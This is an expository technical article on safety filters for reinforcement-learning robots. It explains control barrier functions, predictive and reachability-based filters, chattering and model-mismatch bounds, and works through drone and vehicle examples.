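# Safety filters for reinforcement learning that use simplified system models

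## What a safety filter is and what the learning agent can see of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour. This trial and error works well in games and simulators, but it is harder to accept on a drone or a car, where some errors break the machine or injure somebody. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes and changes any that could lead to a constraint violation, such as a collision. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) divide the filter's work into monitoring and intervention. They add that every filter can be viewed as relying on a fallback strategy, a way of keeping the system safe if the agent's plan turns out to be dangerous.

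A filter has to judge an action before it happens, so it usually predicts the result with a simplified model of how the system moves, which control papers call the nominal model. The agent usually has no access to that model, so it may use many trials to learn how the system behaves even though the filter already has a rough description of it.

### The filtering loop

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) placed a safety filter between a learning agent and a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor drone that had to follow a reference path without breaking constraints on its state and control inputs. At time step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$ (for a drone, its position, orientation and velocity) and proposes an action $a_t$. From the state and the proposed action, the filter uses its model to check whether the action obeys the constraints now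 and leaves a way to obey them later. If it does, the action passes unchanged; if not, the filter replaces it. Some filters, including the drone's, substitute the closest safe action, which is called a projection. Others substitute the action of a backup controller, however far it is from the proposal, which is called an override.

What reaches the motors is the executed action $\tilde a_t = \phi(s_t, a_t)$, where $\phi$ stands for the filter. The difference between $a_t$ and $\tilde a_t$ is the correction. The system then moves to a new state, the agent receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again. In terms of the filter's model $\bar f$, the new state is

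$$s_{t+1} = \bar f(s_t, \tilde a_t) + w_t .$$

The term $w_t$ is the model mismatch, the difference between the next state the model predicts and the actual next state. Its value is unknown to the filter in advance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume only that $w_t$ lies in a bounded set $W$, and their filter searches for an action that keeps the system safe for every value in that set.

One consequence matters for everything that follows. The agent proposed $a_t$, but the new state and the reward belong to $\tilde a_t$.

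### What the agent learns from

The standard description of the agent's problem is a Markov decision process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. Rewards add up over time to the return,

$$g_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy $\pi$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J$. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions and draws from it, so some exploration comes built in.

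Where actions are continuous, as motor commands are, most algorithms train two things together. One is the policy, typically a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The other is the critic, a learned estimate $q(s,a)$ of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and keeps to its policy afterwards. The critic guides the policy through a policy gradient, an estimate of how the expected return changes with $\theta$. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, set out the two usual forms. For a deterministic policy,

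$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a q(s,a)\right],$$

which uses the slope of the critic: in which direction should the action move for the return to rise? For a stochastic policy,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $\Psi$ scores the action that the agent drew, for instance by how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Nothing here differentiates the critic with respect to the action. The update simply makes actions with good scores likelier. Either way the algorithm estimates the gradient from records of state, action, next state and reward, and so it matters a good deal which action goes into the record.

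*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes model-based algorithms, which learn an explicit model of the dynamics and use it to improve the policy, from model-free ones, which don't. A filtered agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) focuses on model-free agents, but the methods it covers still rely on a model to check each action.

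### Why the filter needs a model, and why the model is simple

According to Krasowski and colleagues, methods for provable safety apply only where a model of the safety-relevant dynamics exists. The filter needs a model because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. A drone heading for a wall, for example, may already be too fast to stop. The filter must therefore predict which actions leave some way of staying safe for all later time, and allow only those actions, called the safe action set. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognise dangerous states from data, but Hsu and colleagues caution that filters built on such networks come with no guarantees.

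The model a safety filter uses for prediction can be very crude. In *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) treat a quadrotor as a point in a plane. Their full model describes the drone with ten numbers (three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity). The reduced model keeps only the two horizontal coordinates and assumes that the position changes at the commanded velocity. A real quadrotor must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so its actual velocity differs from the commanded one for a while. Cohen and colleagues rely on the drone's existing tracking controller to correct this difference. They prove that keeping the point safe also keeps the drone safe, up to a margin for remaining error, if the tracking error shrinks fast enough compared with the rate at which the filter lets the drone approach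 the boundary.

Speed is one reason to accept such a crude model. The filter must finish its calculation within each control cycle, and some of the preparatory work is even more demanding. The computation needed to find the largest possible safe set on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit at six. The full quadrotor model exceeds that limit, while the point model is well below it. Provability is another reason, because a guarantee needs a model with a convenient structure and a bound on whatever the model omits. Sometimes no better model is available, as in Brunke and colleagues' example of a robot carrying a payload with an unknown mass distribution.

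Safety also tends to require less knowledge of the system than one might expect. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024), which demonstrates its method on a hopping robot, observes that safety often depends on only some of the state variables. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021) makes a similar case that point models of robot teams and unicycle models of wheeled robots are extremely useful even though they are overly simplistic. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) grants that no reduced model is ever fully accurate, and researchers are still working out when one suffices. In *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures*, de Sa and Ames (2026) give necessary and sufficient conditions for a smooth safe set of the full system to exist above that of the reduced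 one. They also derive topological obstructions to a mechanical system tracking a safe reduced model.

A model can be good enough for a safety filter and still be a poor guide to the task. A filter can tolerate a model that errs on the side of caution. Krasowski and colleagues ask that the model be conformant, meaning that its predictions cover everything relevant that the real system might do. A filter with such a model will reject some safe actions, but it will not pass an unsafe one. Planning is less tolerant of errors in either direction, because the agent needs to know which of two safe actions earns more reward, and a wide range of predicted outcomes may not be precise enough to tell. The point model cannot predict how tightly a drone can corner, which is most of what an agent would need to know to race. It doesn't include the reward either, and Hsu and colleagues consider it an advantage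 of filters that engineers can design them without knowing the task.

Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point to further difficulties. Engineers may know only the part of the dynamics that is relevant to safety, or may have only local safety information, such as from a sensor that detects nearby obstacles. Model errors also compound when an algorithm simulates many steps in a row.

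### Hard safety and limits on expected cost

Work on safe reinforcement learning makes promises of quite different strength. Much of it uses the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $c$ for undesirable events and limits the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \le d .$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) optimises policies under this kind of limit, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still takes it as the standard objective. The limit applies to an average. Suppose that a crash costs 1 and ends the flight, that there is no discounting, and that $d = 0.01$. A policy that crashes on one flight in a hundred then satisfies the constraint. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider this unacceptable where failures are catastrophic,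 and require instead

$$\Pr\left[s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\right] = 1,$$

with $\mathcal{F}$ the set of failure states. This is hard safety: no budget, and no trading of a violation on one flight against good behaviour on the others. Brunke and colleagues place a probabilistic constraint between the two, one that must hold with at least a stated probability.

The weaker promise has the practical advantage that nobody has to supply a model. An agent under an expected-cost limit can learn what is dangerous from experience, though that experience includes violations. Hard safety during training has to draw on prior knowledge, which the filter's model provides. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's assumptions and covers only mismatches inside $W$. Hsu and colleagues make the same point in rejecting the complaint that filters promise absolute safety. They argue that a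 guarantee holds within an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions for which engineers built the system.

### Four levels of access

Engineers can choose how much of the filter the agent sees. There are four levels of exposure, which differ in what the agent can learn from a single filtered step.

| Level of access | What the agent has after one step |
|---|---|
| Nothing (an opaque filter) | The state, its own proposal, the reward and the next state |
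| The corrections | The executed action as well, or at least a signal that the filter changed the proposal |
| The safe action set, or the filter's derivative | The other actions that the filter would have passed, or how the executed action would shift with a small change in the proposal |
| The model | A prediction for any action in any state the model covers |

The agent cannot see an opaque filter's rule, corrections or model. It trains in a filtered environment, which combines the system and its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains opposing robot policies in this way across 8,192 parallel simulations. The policies get no explicit information about the filters, and their reward has no term for overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps safety out of the task reward, though its filter is a learned network. The filter still affects such agents through the states and rewards they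 receive, but they have no separate record of what it did.

(A filter that engineers attach only after training is a different case, because then the training data contain no trace of it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried this on their drone, and the controller tracked its path poorly once the filter began to intervene.)

When the executed action is available, the designer must choose how to use it in training. Krasowski and colleagues describe three options, which are to record the executed action in place of the proposal, to keep the proposal and subtract a penalty from the reward when the filter intervenes, or to combine the two. Their overview lists seventeen general-purpose methods that replace or project actions. Five of these train on the proposal alone, six add a penalty, two record the executed action, and four fit none of these categories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),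 a general text, argues that the critic should train on the executed action, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never took place. This is sound advice for a critic of the original system, but a critic that treats the filter as part of the environment can consistently use the proposal. There is also reason to prefer the proposal for algorithms that learn only from their current policy's own actions.

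A correction shows how the filter changed one proposed action, while the safe action set covers every action the agent could propose. Action masking uses this set to restrict the agent's choice in advance, so the filter never has to correct anything. The filter's derivative gives more local information, namely how the filtered action changes when the proposal changes slightly. Markgraf and colleagues study agents whose policy includes the projection as its last layer, so computing the policy gradient with respect to $\theta$ involves differentiating through the filter.

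At the highest level, the agent trains on the model's predictions. Emam and colleagues use one partly learned dynamics model both in the filter and to generate short synthetic trajectories for the agent. They assume that the reward function and safety constraints are known beforehand. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the dynamics model from data, trains the filter entirely on simulated experience from that model, and then trains the agent on simulated and real experience together.

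Researchers disagree about whether an agent loses anything at the lower levels. Emam and colleagues argue that treating the filter as part of the unknown dynamics can impede learning, while Oh and colleagues claim to prove that an agent unaware of a sufficiently permissive filter loses nothing in final performance. A loss could mean a lower final return or more trials to reach it. The lower levels may also have advantages. Markgraf and colleagues note that a filter placed in the environment leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and an agent that never trains on the filter's model cannot learn false predictions from it.

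## How a filter computes a safe action from a simplified model

How much an agent could learn from its filter depends on what the filter computes at each step. The most obvious design, which predicts the next state with the model and rejects any action that leads straight to a violation, fails on any system with momentum.

### Why checking the next step is not enough

A car that is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres away, the crash became unavoidable half a second ago. But a check that looks only a tenth of a second ahead will not detect the danger until the wall is about two metres away, because that is how far the car travels in that time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats such delayed consequences as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, yet Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that the "safety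 layers" in several reinforcement learning papers try to prevent violations only at the next time step.

Looking further ahead doesn't cure the problem by itself, because a prediction of fifty steps can still end in a state where braking no longer helps. Control theorists rely instead on a control-invariant set, a set of states that some controller can keep the system inside for ever. In symbols, a set $\Omega$ has this property if a controller $\pi_b$ exists such that

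$$\bar f(s, \pi_b(s)) + w \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } s \in \Omega \text{ and every } w \in W .$$

If $\Omega$ also contains no failure state, the filter needs to predict only one step ahead, provided it checks that the next state is in $\Omega$ and not just that the car hasn't crashed. Every state in $\Omega$ has at least one action that keeps the system in $\Omega$, so a system that starts there and receives only such actions stays safe indefinitely. For the car, one such set is all states with a remaining distance of at least $v^2/10$ at speed $v$, since full braking never takes the car out of it. The car at 30 metres and 20 m/s is outside this set because it would need at least 40 metres at that speed.

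Some control-invariant set is usually easy to find. A parked car is safe as long as it stays parked, though as Hsu and colleagues remark, customers may return a robot that doesn't do anything. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that settled for the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. The useful object is the largest control-invariant set without failures, $\Omega^*$, which gives the largest safe action set:

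$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : \bar f(s,a) + w \in \Omega^* \text{ for every } w \in W \,\} .$$

A perfect filter passes every proposal in this set and replaces every other proposal with a member of it. Oh and colleagues assume a perfect filter in their proof about agents that are unaware of the filter. According to Hsu and colleagues, no tractable method produces a perfect filter for most robots of practical interest. Engineers therefore use a smaller $\Omega$, which makes the filter also reject some safe actions.

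### Projection, override and masking

Once a filter can tell safe actions from unsafe ones, it still has to decide what to execute when the agent proposes an unsafe one. Projection picks the closest safe action:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{a'} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| a' - a \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s, a') \le 0 ,$$

where the constraints $c$ describe the safe action set. A safe proposal is at distance zero from itself and passes unchanged. What counts as closest depends on the units, so engineers can weight the components, for instance to make a change in steering more expensive than a change in speed.

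The closest safe action is unique if the safe action set is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two safe actions is also safe. The set is not convex for a robot driving toward a pillar, because it can pass on the left or the right, but the average of the two leads into the pillar. A proposal to drive straight ahead then has two closest safe actions, and a tiny change in the proposal switches the result from one side to the other. Markgraf and colleagues assume convexity to rule this out. They consider the assumption mild because engineers commonly replace the true set with a simple convex shape inside it, such as a polytope or an ellipsoid. In the pillar example, that shape would contain only one of the two ways around. Whether or not the set is convex, projection maps many different proposals to the same boundary point (action aliasing), so it is hard to tell from the filtered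 action how bad the proposal was.

An override executes $\pi_b(s)$, the backup controller's action, whenever a proposed action fails the safety check, however far apart the two actions are. This requires only a yes-or-no test of the proposed action and a backup controller that engineers trust. It solves no optimisation problem and works whether or not the safe action set is convex. However, the intervention can be stronger than necessary. For example, a driver who turns slightly too sharply may get full braking.

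Masking restricts the agent to the safe action set before it chooses an action. If there are only a few discrete actions, masking deletes the unsafe ones. Continuous actions are harder because the agent needs an explicit description of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues note that methods which sample from this set, or map actions into its interior, often need its centre or boundary points, so the set must have a shape that makes these quick to compute. Projection can instead work directly with the constraints.

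### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ assigns each state $s$ a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. By this theorem, under a mild condition on the slope of $h$, a system that starts in the safe set stays there if and only if $h$ is not decreasing at any point on the boundary.

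Nagumo's condition places no limit on the system in the interior, so a filter based on it alone would do nothing until the last moment. Some later methods demanded that $h$ never decrease anywhere, which is safe but far too strict, because a car could then never move closer to anything. The modern condition lies between the two:

$$\dot h(s, a) \ge -\alpha(h(s)) ,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as the margin shrinks and reaches zero at the boundary.

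The simplified model supplies the left-hand side. Ames and colleagues assume dynamics of the form $\dot s = \bar f(s) + \bar g(s)\,a$, where $\bar f$ now stands for how the state drifts without any action and $\bar g$ for how actions push it. The chain rule gives

$$\dot h(s,a) = \nabla h(s)^\top \bar f(s) + \nabla h(s)^\top \bar g(s)\, a .$$

The action enters linearly. Minimising the squared distance to the proposal under a linear constraint is a quadratic program, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem, and a computer can solve it at every control cycle. With one constraint and no limits on the actuators there is even a formula. Write $L = \nabla h^\top \bar g$ for the sensitivity of $\dot h$ to the action, and $\psi = \dot h(s,a) + \alpha(h)$ for the amount by which the proposal satisfies the condition. The executed action is then

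$$\tilde a = a + \frac{\max(0, -\psi)}{\|L\|^2}\, L^\top .$$

If $\psi \ge 0$, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the action in the direction that increases $\dot h$ fastest, by just enough for the condition to hold with equality.

A one-dimensional vehicle makes this concrete. It has a margin of $h$ metres before a limit, and its action is its approach speed $u$. The filter runs every 0.1 seconds, and its model predicts that the next margin will be

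$$h' = h - 0.1u .$$

With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the margin may shrink by at most $0.1 \times 2h = 0.2h$ in one step, so the rule is $h' \ge 0.8h$. Substituting the model gives $h - 0.1u \ge 0.8h$, or $u \le 2h$. Suppose $h = 2$ and the agent proposes 6 m/s. The predicted margin of 1.4 metres is below the required 1.6, so projection reduces the speed to 4 m/s. If the agent keeps proposing 6 m/s, the filter executes 3.2 m/s in the next step and 2.56 m/s in the one after. The margin shrinks by a fifth each step, so it is about 21 centimetres after one second and never reaches zero in the model. An override whose backup is to stop would have executed 0 m/s at once, and a mask would have limited the agent's choices to speeds up to 4 m/s.

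The factor of 0.8 is a design choice. The vehicle in this model can stop within a single step, so requiring only $h' \ge 0$ would also keep it safe, even though it would allow speeds of up to 20 m/s with two metres to go. Hsu and colleagues show that a sampled rule of this kind preserves safety if $\alpha(h)$ is smaller than $h$ divided by the step length, which is $10h$ here. The filter uses $2h$, which is well below that limit and leaves some room for errors in the model.

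Real actuators make $h$ much harder to choose. Slowing from 4 to 3.2 m/s in a tenth of a second means braking at 8 m/s², which a good car can do on a dry road. Ten metres from the limit, the same rule permits 20 m/s and then requires 16 m/s one step later. That would take 40 m/s², which is beyond any ordinary car. The distance to the limit therefore no longer works as a barrier function once the model includes the brakes. For $h$ to be valid, every state must have at least one available action that meets the condition, and engineers have to establish this before the filter runs.

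Ames and colleagues describe a way to build such a function from an evading manoeuvre, a fixed controller $\beta$ such as full braking or a swerve. Let $\rho(s)$ measure how far a state is from violating the constraints, and let $\varphi_\beta(\tau, s)$ be the state that the model predicts after $\tau$ seconds of the manoeuvre. Then

$$h(s) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0}\, \rho\big(\varphi_\beta(\tau, s)\big)$$

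is the smallest margin the system would ever have if it began the manoeuvre now. For a car at distance $d$ that can brake at 5 m/s², the formula gives $h = d - v^2/10$, so the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s has $h = -10$. Under mild conditions this $h$ is a valid barrier function, and the manoeuvre itself always satisfies the rule inside the safe set. If the formula has no closed form, the filter must simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the slope of $h$ numerically, which becomes expensive as the number of state variables grows. For polynomial dynamics, engineers can also search for a polynomial $h$ by computer in advance.

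Another difficulty arises when the action affects $h$ only after a delay. If the action is an acceleration and $h$ is the distance, then $\dot h = -v$ doesn't contain the action, so the quadratic program has nothing to adjust. Exponential barrier functions instead limit a higher derivative that does contain the action, here $\ddot h$, with gains that engineers choose to suit the starting state. Ames and colleagues report simulations in which a two-legged robot uses these functions to place its feet on stepping stones, where missing by a few centimetres would make it fall.

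If $h$ is a valid barrier function and its slope doesn't vanish on the boundary of the set, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the system in the set forever. The same condition also drives the state back towards the set if noise has pushed it out. The condition isn't needlessly strict either. Ames and colleagues prove that if the set is closed and bounded, the slope of $h$ doesn't vanish on its boundary, and some controller can keep the system inside, then $h$ satisfies the condition on the set for some $\alpha$. These results apply in continuous time, while a real filter holds each action for a whole control cycle, so practical versions usually enforce a slightly stricter condition. A barrier filter takes very little computation online. Most of the difficulty is in finding $h$ beforehand, and Hsu and colleagues say no general and scalable method exists for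 this.

### The predictive safety filter

A filter can also do without a formula for the safe set and instead search, at each step, for a plan that proves the proposed action harmless. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed their predictive safety filter in this way. It borrows from model predictive control, a technique in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and executes only the beginning of each plan. In its simplest form, with a perfect model, the filter solves

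$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}} \| a - a_0 \| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_0 = s_t, \quad z_{i+1} = \bar f(z_i, a_i), \quad z_i \in X, \quad a_i \in U, \quad z_N \in S_{\text{term}} .$$

Here $a$ is the agent's proposal, $N$ is the horizon, $z_i$ is the state that the model predicts $i$ steps ahead, and $X$ and $U$ are the sets of permitted states and actions. The terminal set $S_{\text{term}}$ contains states from which a simple, known controller keeps the system safe indefinitely. The filter executes $a_0$, the only action that has to be close to the proposal. The remaining actions form a backup plan, which shows that the system can still reach the terminal set safely after $a_0$. In normal operation, the system never executes them. At the next step, the agent makes a new proposal and the filter solves the problem again.

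If the filter cannot find a plan at some step, Wabersich and Zeilinger's method falls back on the previous one. That plan led to the terminal set in $N$ steps, and the system has executed its first action, so the remaining actions lead there in $N-1$ steps and solve the same problem with a horizon of $N-1$. If the full problem remains unsolvable, the filter shortens the horizon again at each step until the system reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller takes over. The filter returns to the full horizon as soon as it can find a plan of that length. One successful plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the system safe at all later times.

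If the terminal controller also keeps the system inside the terminal set, the filter never has to shorten its horizon. It can form a new $N$-step plan by appending one action from the terminal controller to the rest of the old plan. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) uses this argument to prove recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution at one step, it has one at every later step.

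The terminal set and the horizon determine how much freedom the agent keeps. Suppose the car with 5 m/s² brakes has a filter whose terminal set is standing still and whose horizon is 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. Each plan must bring the car to rest within two seconds, so the filter limits the car to about 10 m/s, even on an empty road. A longer horizon would raise this limit, but the filter would have to solve a larger optimization problem at every step. A larger terminal set would be easier to reach.

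The predictive filter relies on its model more than a barrier filter does, because it must predict whole trajectories, not just the immediate change in one function. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow the model to be learned from data and restrict plans to regions where the data make it reliable. To account for prediction errors, the full version of their filter tightens the constraints a little more at each step of the plan. For any chosen tightening, the system satisfies all constraints at all times with the required probability if the first plan is feasible and the model error is small enough.

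Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that an agent had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) with limited torque. The angle had to stay between −60° and 185°, so the agent could overshoot by no more than five degrees. The filter started with a little data from around the hanging position and updated its model after each episode of 70 steps. It planned 20 steps ahead to a terminal set near the hanging position, where applying no torque was safe. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds, the agent had brought the pendulum upright without violating the constraints, while the same learning policy without a filter violated them. The filter intervened less often as its model improved. However, the system has only two state variables, and they chose the tightening by experiment and random sampling, so the trial is weaker evidence for the theorem than for the basic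 mechanism.

This design requires less preparation than barrier functions but more computation during operation. Engineers only have to find a terminal set, its controller and the tightening in advance, but the filter must solve an optimisation problem over $N$ actions in every control cycle. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that this suits complex systems with many state variables, because the filter only has to establish safety for the current state, not for every possible starting state. They add that filters that rely on a precomputed set usually cannot handle constraints that change during operation.

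Model predictive shielding is a simpler related method that replaces the optimisation with a simulation. The filter simulates the system taking the proposed action once and then following a fixed backup controller. If the simulated trajectory safely reaches the terminal set, the filter allows the action; otherwise, it switches to the backup controller. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in an unmapped building, whose filter allows an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop within the space it has already seen to be free. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this method with two others that use a backup controller, gatekeeper and backup control barrier functions, by where each leaves the agent's actions unchanged.

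The two traditions have also begun to merge. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) addresses the problem that a small deviation from the model can leave a predictive filter without any feasible plan. It adds a planning problem that allows but penalizes constraint violations, so a solution always exists. These solutions steer the system back to where the original filter works. The paper shows that this additional problem itself supplies a barrier function.

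### Filters built on precomputed sets

If the model is small enough, engineers can compute the largest safe set before the system ever moves. The standard method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which treats safety as a game between the controller and the model mismatch. Let $m(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the nearest failure, with a negative sign inside the failure set. The computation starts at a final time $H$ with $V_H(s) = m(s)$ and works backwards:

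$$V_k(s) = \min\Big\{\, m(s),\; \max_{a}\, \min_{w \in W}\, V_{k+1}\big(\bar f(s,a) + w\big) \Big\} .$$

$V_k(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will have between step $k$ and the end if the controller always chooses the action that maximizes this margin and the mismatch always takes the value that minimizes it. The computer stores $V_k(s)$ for every point on a grid of states. The values usually stop changing after enough backward steps, and the result, $V(s)$, then covers all future time. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form $\Omega^*$. A backup controller that takes the maximizing action in each state preserves safety wherever possible.

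Online, the filter only has to predict the next state under the proposed action and look up $V$ for the worst mismatch. If the value is not negative, it passes the action. Otherwise it executes the stored backup action. Up to numerical error from the grid, this filter is perfect in the sense defined earlier, meaning that it intervenes only when an action would immediately take the system out of $\Omega^*$. The guarantee holds for every mismatch in $W$. But the resources the grid requires limit the method to small models, and a new obstacle or a changed constraint can make the stored values invalid.

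Other filters precompute something smaller. Markgraf and colleagues use robust control-invariant sets in their experiments and project the agent's action onto the actions that keep the system inside the set. Reachability-based trajectory design, another method that Hsu and colleagues review, starts from a family of planned manoeuvres. Engineers compute in advance how far the real system might stray from each one. During operation, the filter keeps only the manoeuvres for which the system can stop without a collision in every possible outcome, and the agent's objective determines which of these is used.

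For the braking car, the solution of the game is $V = d - v^2/10$, the same function that the evading manoeuvre produced, because full braking is the best any controller can do in front of a wall. In general, the backward computation finds a good manoeuvre that an engineer would otherwise have to guess. Hsu and colleagues also point out that a smooth enough $V$ is itself a valid control barrier function, so a filter can use it in a quadratic program and correct actions gently where the original method would switch to the backup.

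A single theorem covers barrier, predictive and set-based filters. It requires a filter to have a fallback controller, a test that approves an action only if the fallback could keep the system safe afterwards, and a rule that executes only approved actions as long as the fallback itself would pass the test. From any approved starting state, such a filter keeps the system safe whatever the agent proposes. In a barrier filter, the implicit fallback is the action that raises $h$ fastest. The fallback must always remain available, even if the system never uses it.

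If an agent gained access to the filter, the information it could obtain would depend on which of the three constructions the filter used. A precomputed $V$ contains a safety assessment of every state, which the agent could read without predicting anything. A predictive filter doesn't store these assessments, but it contains a model that can simulate whole trajectories. A barrier filter contains a formula for the safety margin and a model of how actions change it, though the model may cover only the few variables on which $h$ depends.

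### Chattering and the multi-step filter

A filter can keep a system safe and still make it behave badly. Suppose the vehicle's filter backs it away from the limit at 2 m/s whenever a proposed speed breaks the rule $u \le 2h$, and the agent proposes 6 m/s at every step. When the margin is 3 metres, the proposal just passes, and the margin falls to 2.4 metres. The filter then backs the vehicle away for three steps until the margin is 3 metres again, and 6 m/s passes once more. The vehicle keeps moving back and forth over the same 60 centimetres, with executed speeds of 6, −2, −2, −2, 6 m/s, and so on.

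When the policy keeps pushing towards the boundary and the filter keeps pushing back, the executed actions oscillate, which control researchers call chattering. Oh and colleagues cite earlier findings that it occurs when the policy doesn't account for the filter. It is especially likely when the filter switches between the policy and a backup, but it can also occur with projection. In the vehicle example, the barrier rule would have slowed the approach smoothly from 6 to 4.8 to 3.84 m/s. A standard predictive filter has no such gradual rule and minimises only the present correction, so it may let a drone fly almost to the boundary and then need a violent manoeuvre to keep it inside. That manoeuvre throws the drone back, and the policy then steers it towards the boundary again.

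Chattering wastes energy and can undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that engineers may not have tested the model or its error bound under such rapid input changes. The model's error can then exceed what the filter allows for, just when the system is closest to violating a constraint.

An earlier remedy, from a filter for miniature race cars, was to add a penalty for changing the input quickly. The trouble is that this also alters rapid actions that are entirely safe. A hard cap on the change would need careful tuning. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead make the filter consider the corrections it will have to make later. Their multi-step filter minimises

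$$J_M = \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w(j)\, \big\| \pi(z_j) - a_j \big\|^2 ,$$

where $\pi(z_j)$ is what the policy would propose in the predicted state $z_j$, and the weights $w(j)$ set how much later corrections count. With $M = 1$ this is the standard filter. The constraints, the terminal set and the backup plan stay as they were, so the safety guarantee carries over unchanged.

The filter needs a prediction of the actions the policy will propose, but the policy may be a neural network with no convenient formula. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several approximations. The most effective was to simulate the policy controlling the nominal model for $M$ steps, without the filter, and use the resulting actions as the predicted proposals. The filter therefore depends on the agent's policy, even though the policy may not take the filter into account.

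Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested the method on real Crazyflie drones, using a reference path that led outside the permitted region. They flew it five times with each of $M = 1$, 2, 5 and 10 steps. *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* gives the weights as $0.85^j$, so the tenth correction counted about a quarter as much as the first. With ten steps, the average peak-to-peak oscillation near the boundary fell from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. Their measure of how fast the inputs changed fell by 80 per cent, and both the largest correction and the overall size of the corrections fell by more than 30 per cent.

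A multi-step filter improves on a standard filter by intervening earlier. A standard filter alters an action only when it finds no safe plan that begins with that action. A multi-step filter may also alter an action that is safe in itself, because the model predicts that the policy's later proposals would otherwise need larger corrections, so the agent cannot conclude from such a correction that its proposal was unsafe.

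## What happens when the simplified model is wrong

The vehicle in the earlier examples moved exactly as its filter predicted. A real vehicle might be on a slight slope or have the wind behind it, and each step would then end a little closer to the limit than the model predicts. Even when the filter checks the vehicle ten times a second, an error of a few centimetres is enough to carry it across the limit.

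### The error bound

The true system can always be written as $s_{t+1} = \bar f(s_t, \tilde a_t) + w_t$, where the error $w_t$ is whatever the model leaves out. The safety guarantee assumes that engineers know a set $W$ containing every error the system will ever produce, and it holds only while that is true. A single error outside $W$ may move the system out of the control-invariant set $\Omega$, to a state where perhaps no action is safe and the theorem no longer applies.

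Suppose the vehicle drifts 0.05 metres towards the limit in every step and its filter doesn't account for this. The filter still enforces $u \le 2h$, so with an agent that keeps pushing forward the margin follows

$$h' = h - 0.1 \times 2h - 0.05 = 0.8h - 0.05 .$$

If the vehicle starts two metres from the limit and the agent proposes 6 m/s, the model predicts that the vehicle will still be 21 centimetres short of the limit after one second, but the real vehicle has just crossed it by then. It keeps going until $h' = h$, at $h = -0.25$, a quarter of a metre beyond the limit. There the filter commands it to reverse at 0.5 m/s, which exactly cancels the drift.

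This failure is fairly mild because the violation is proportional to the error. Twice the drift would put the vehicle half a metre beyond the limit. The system leaves the safe set but stays inside a larger one whose size depends on the error, a property control theorists call input-to-state safety. A violation of a quarter of a metre may not matter if the limit is the edge of a marked-off zone, but it does if the limit is a wall.

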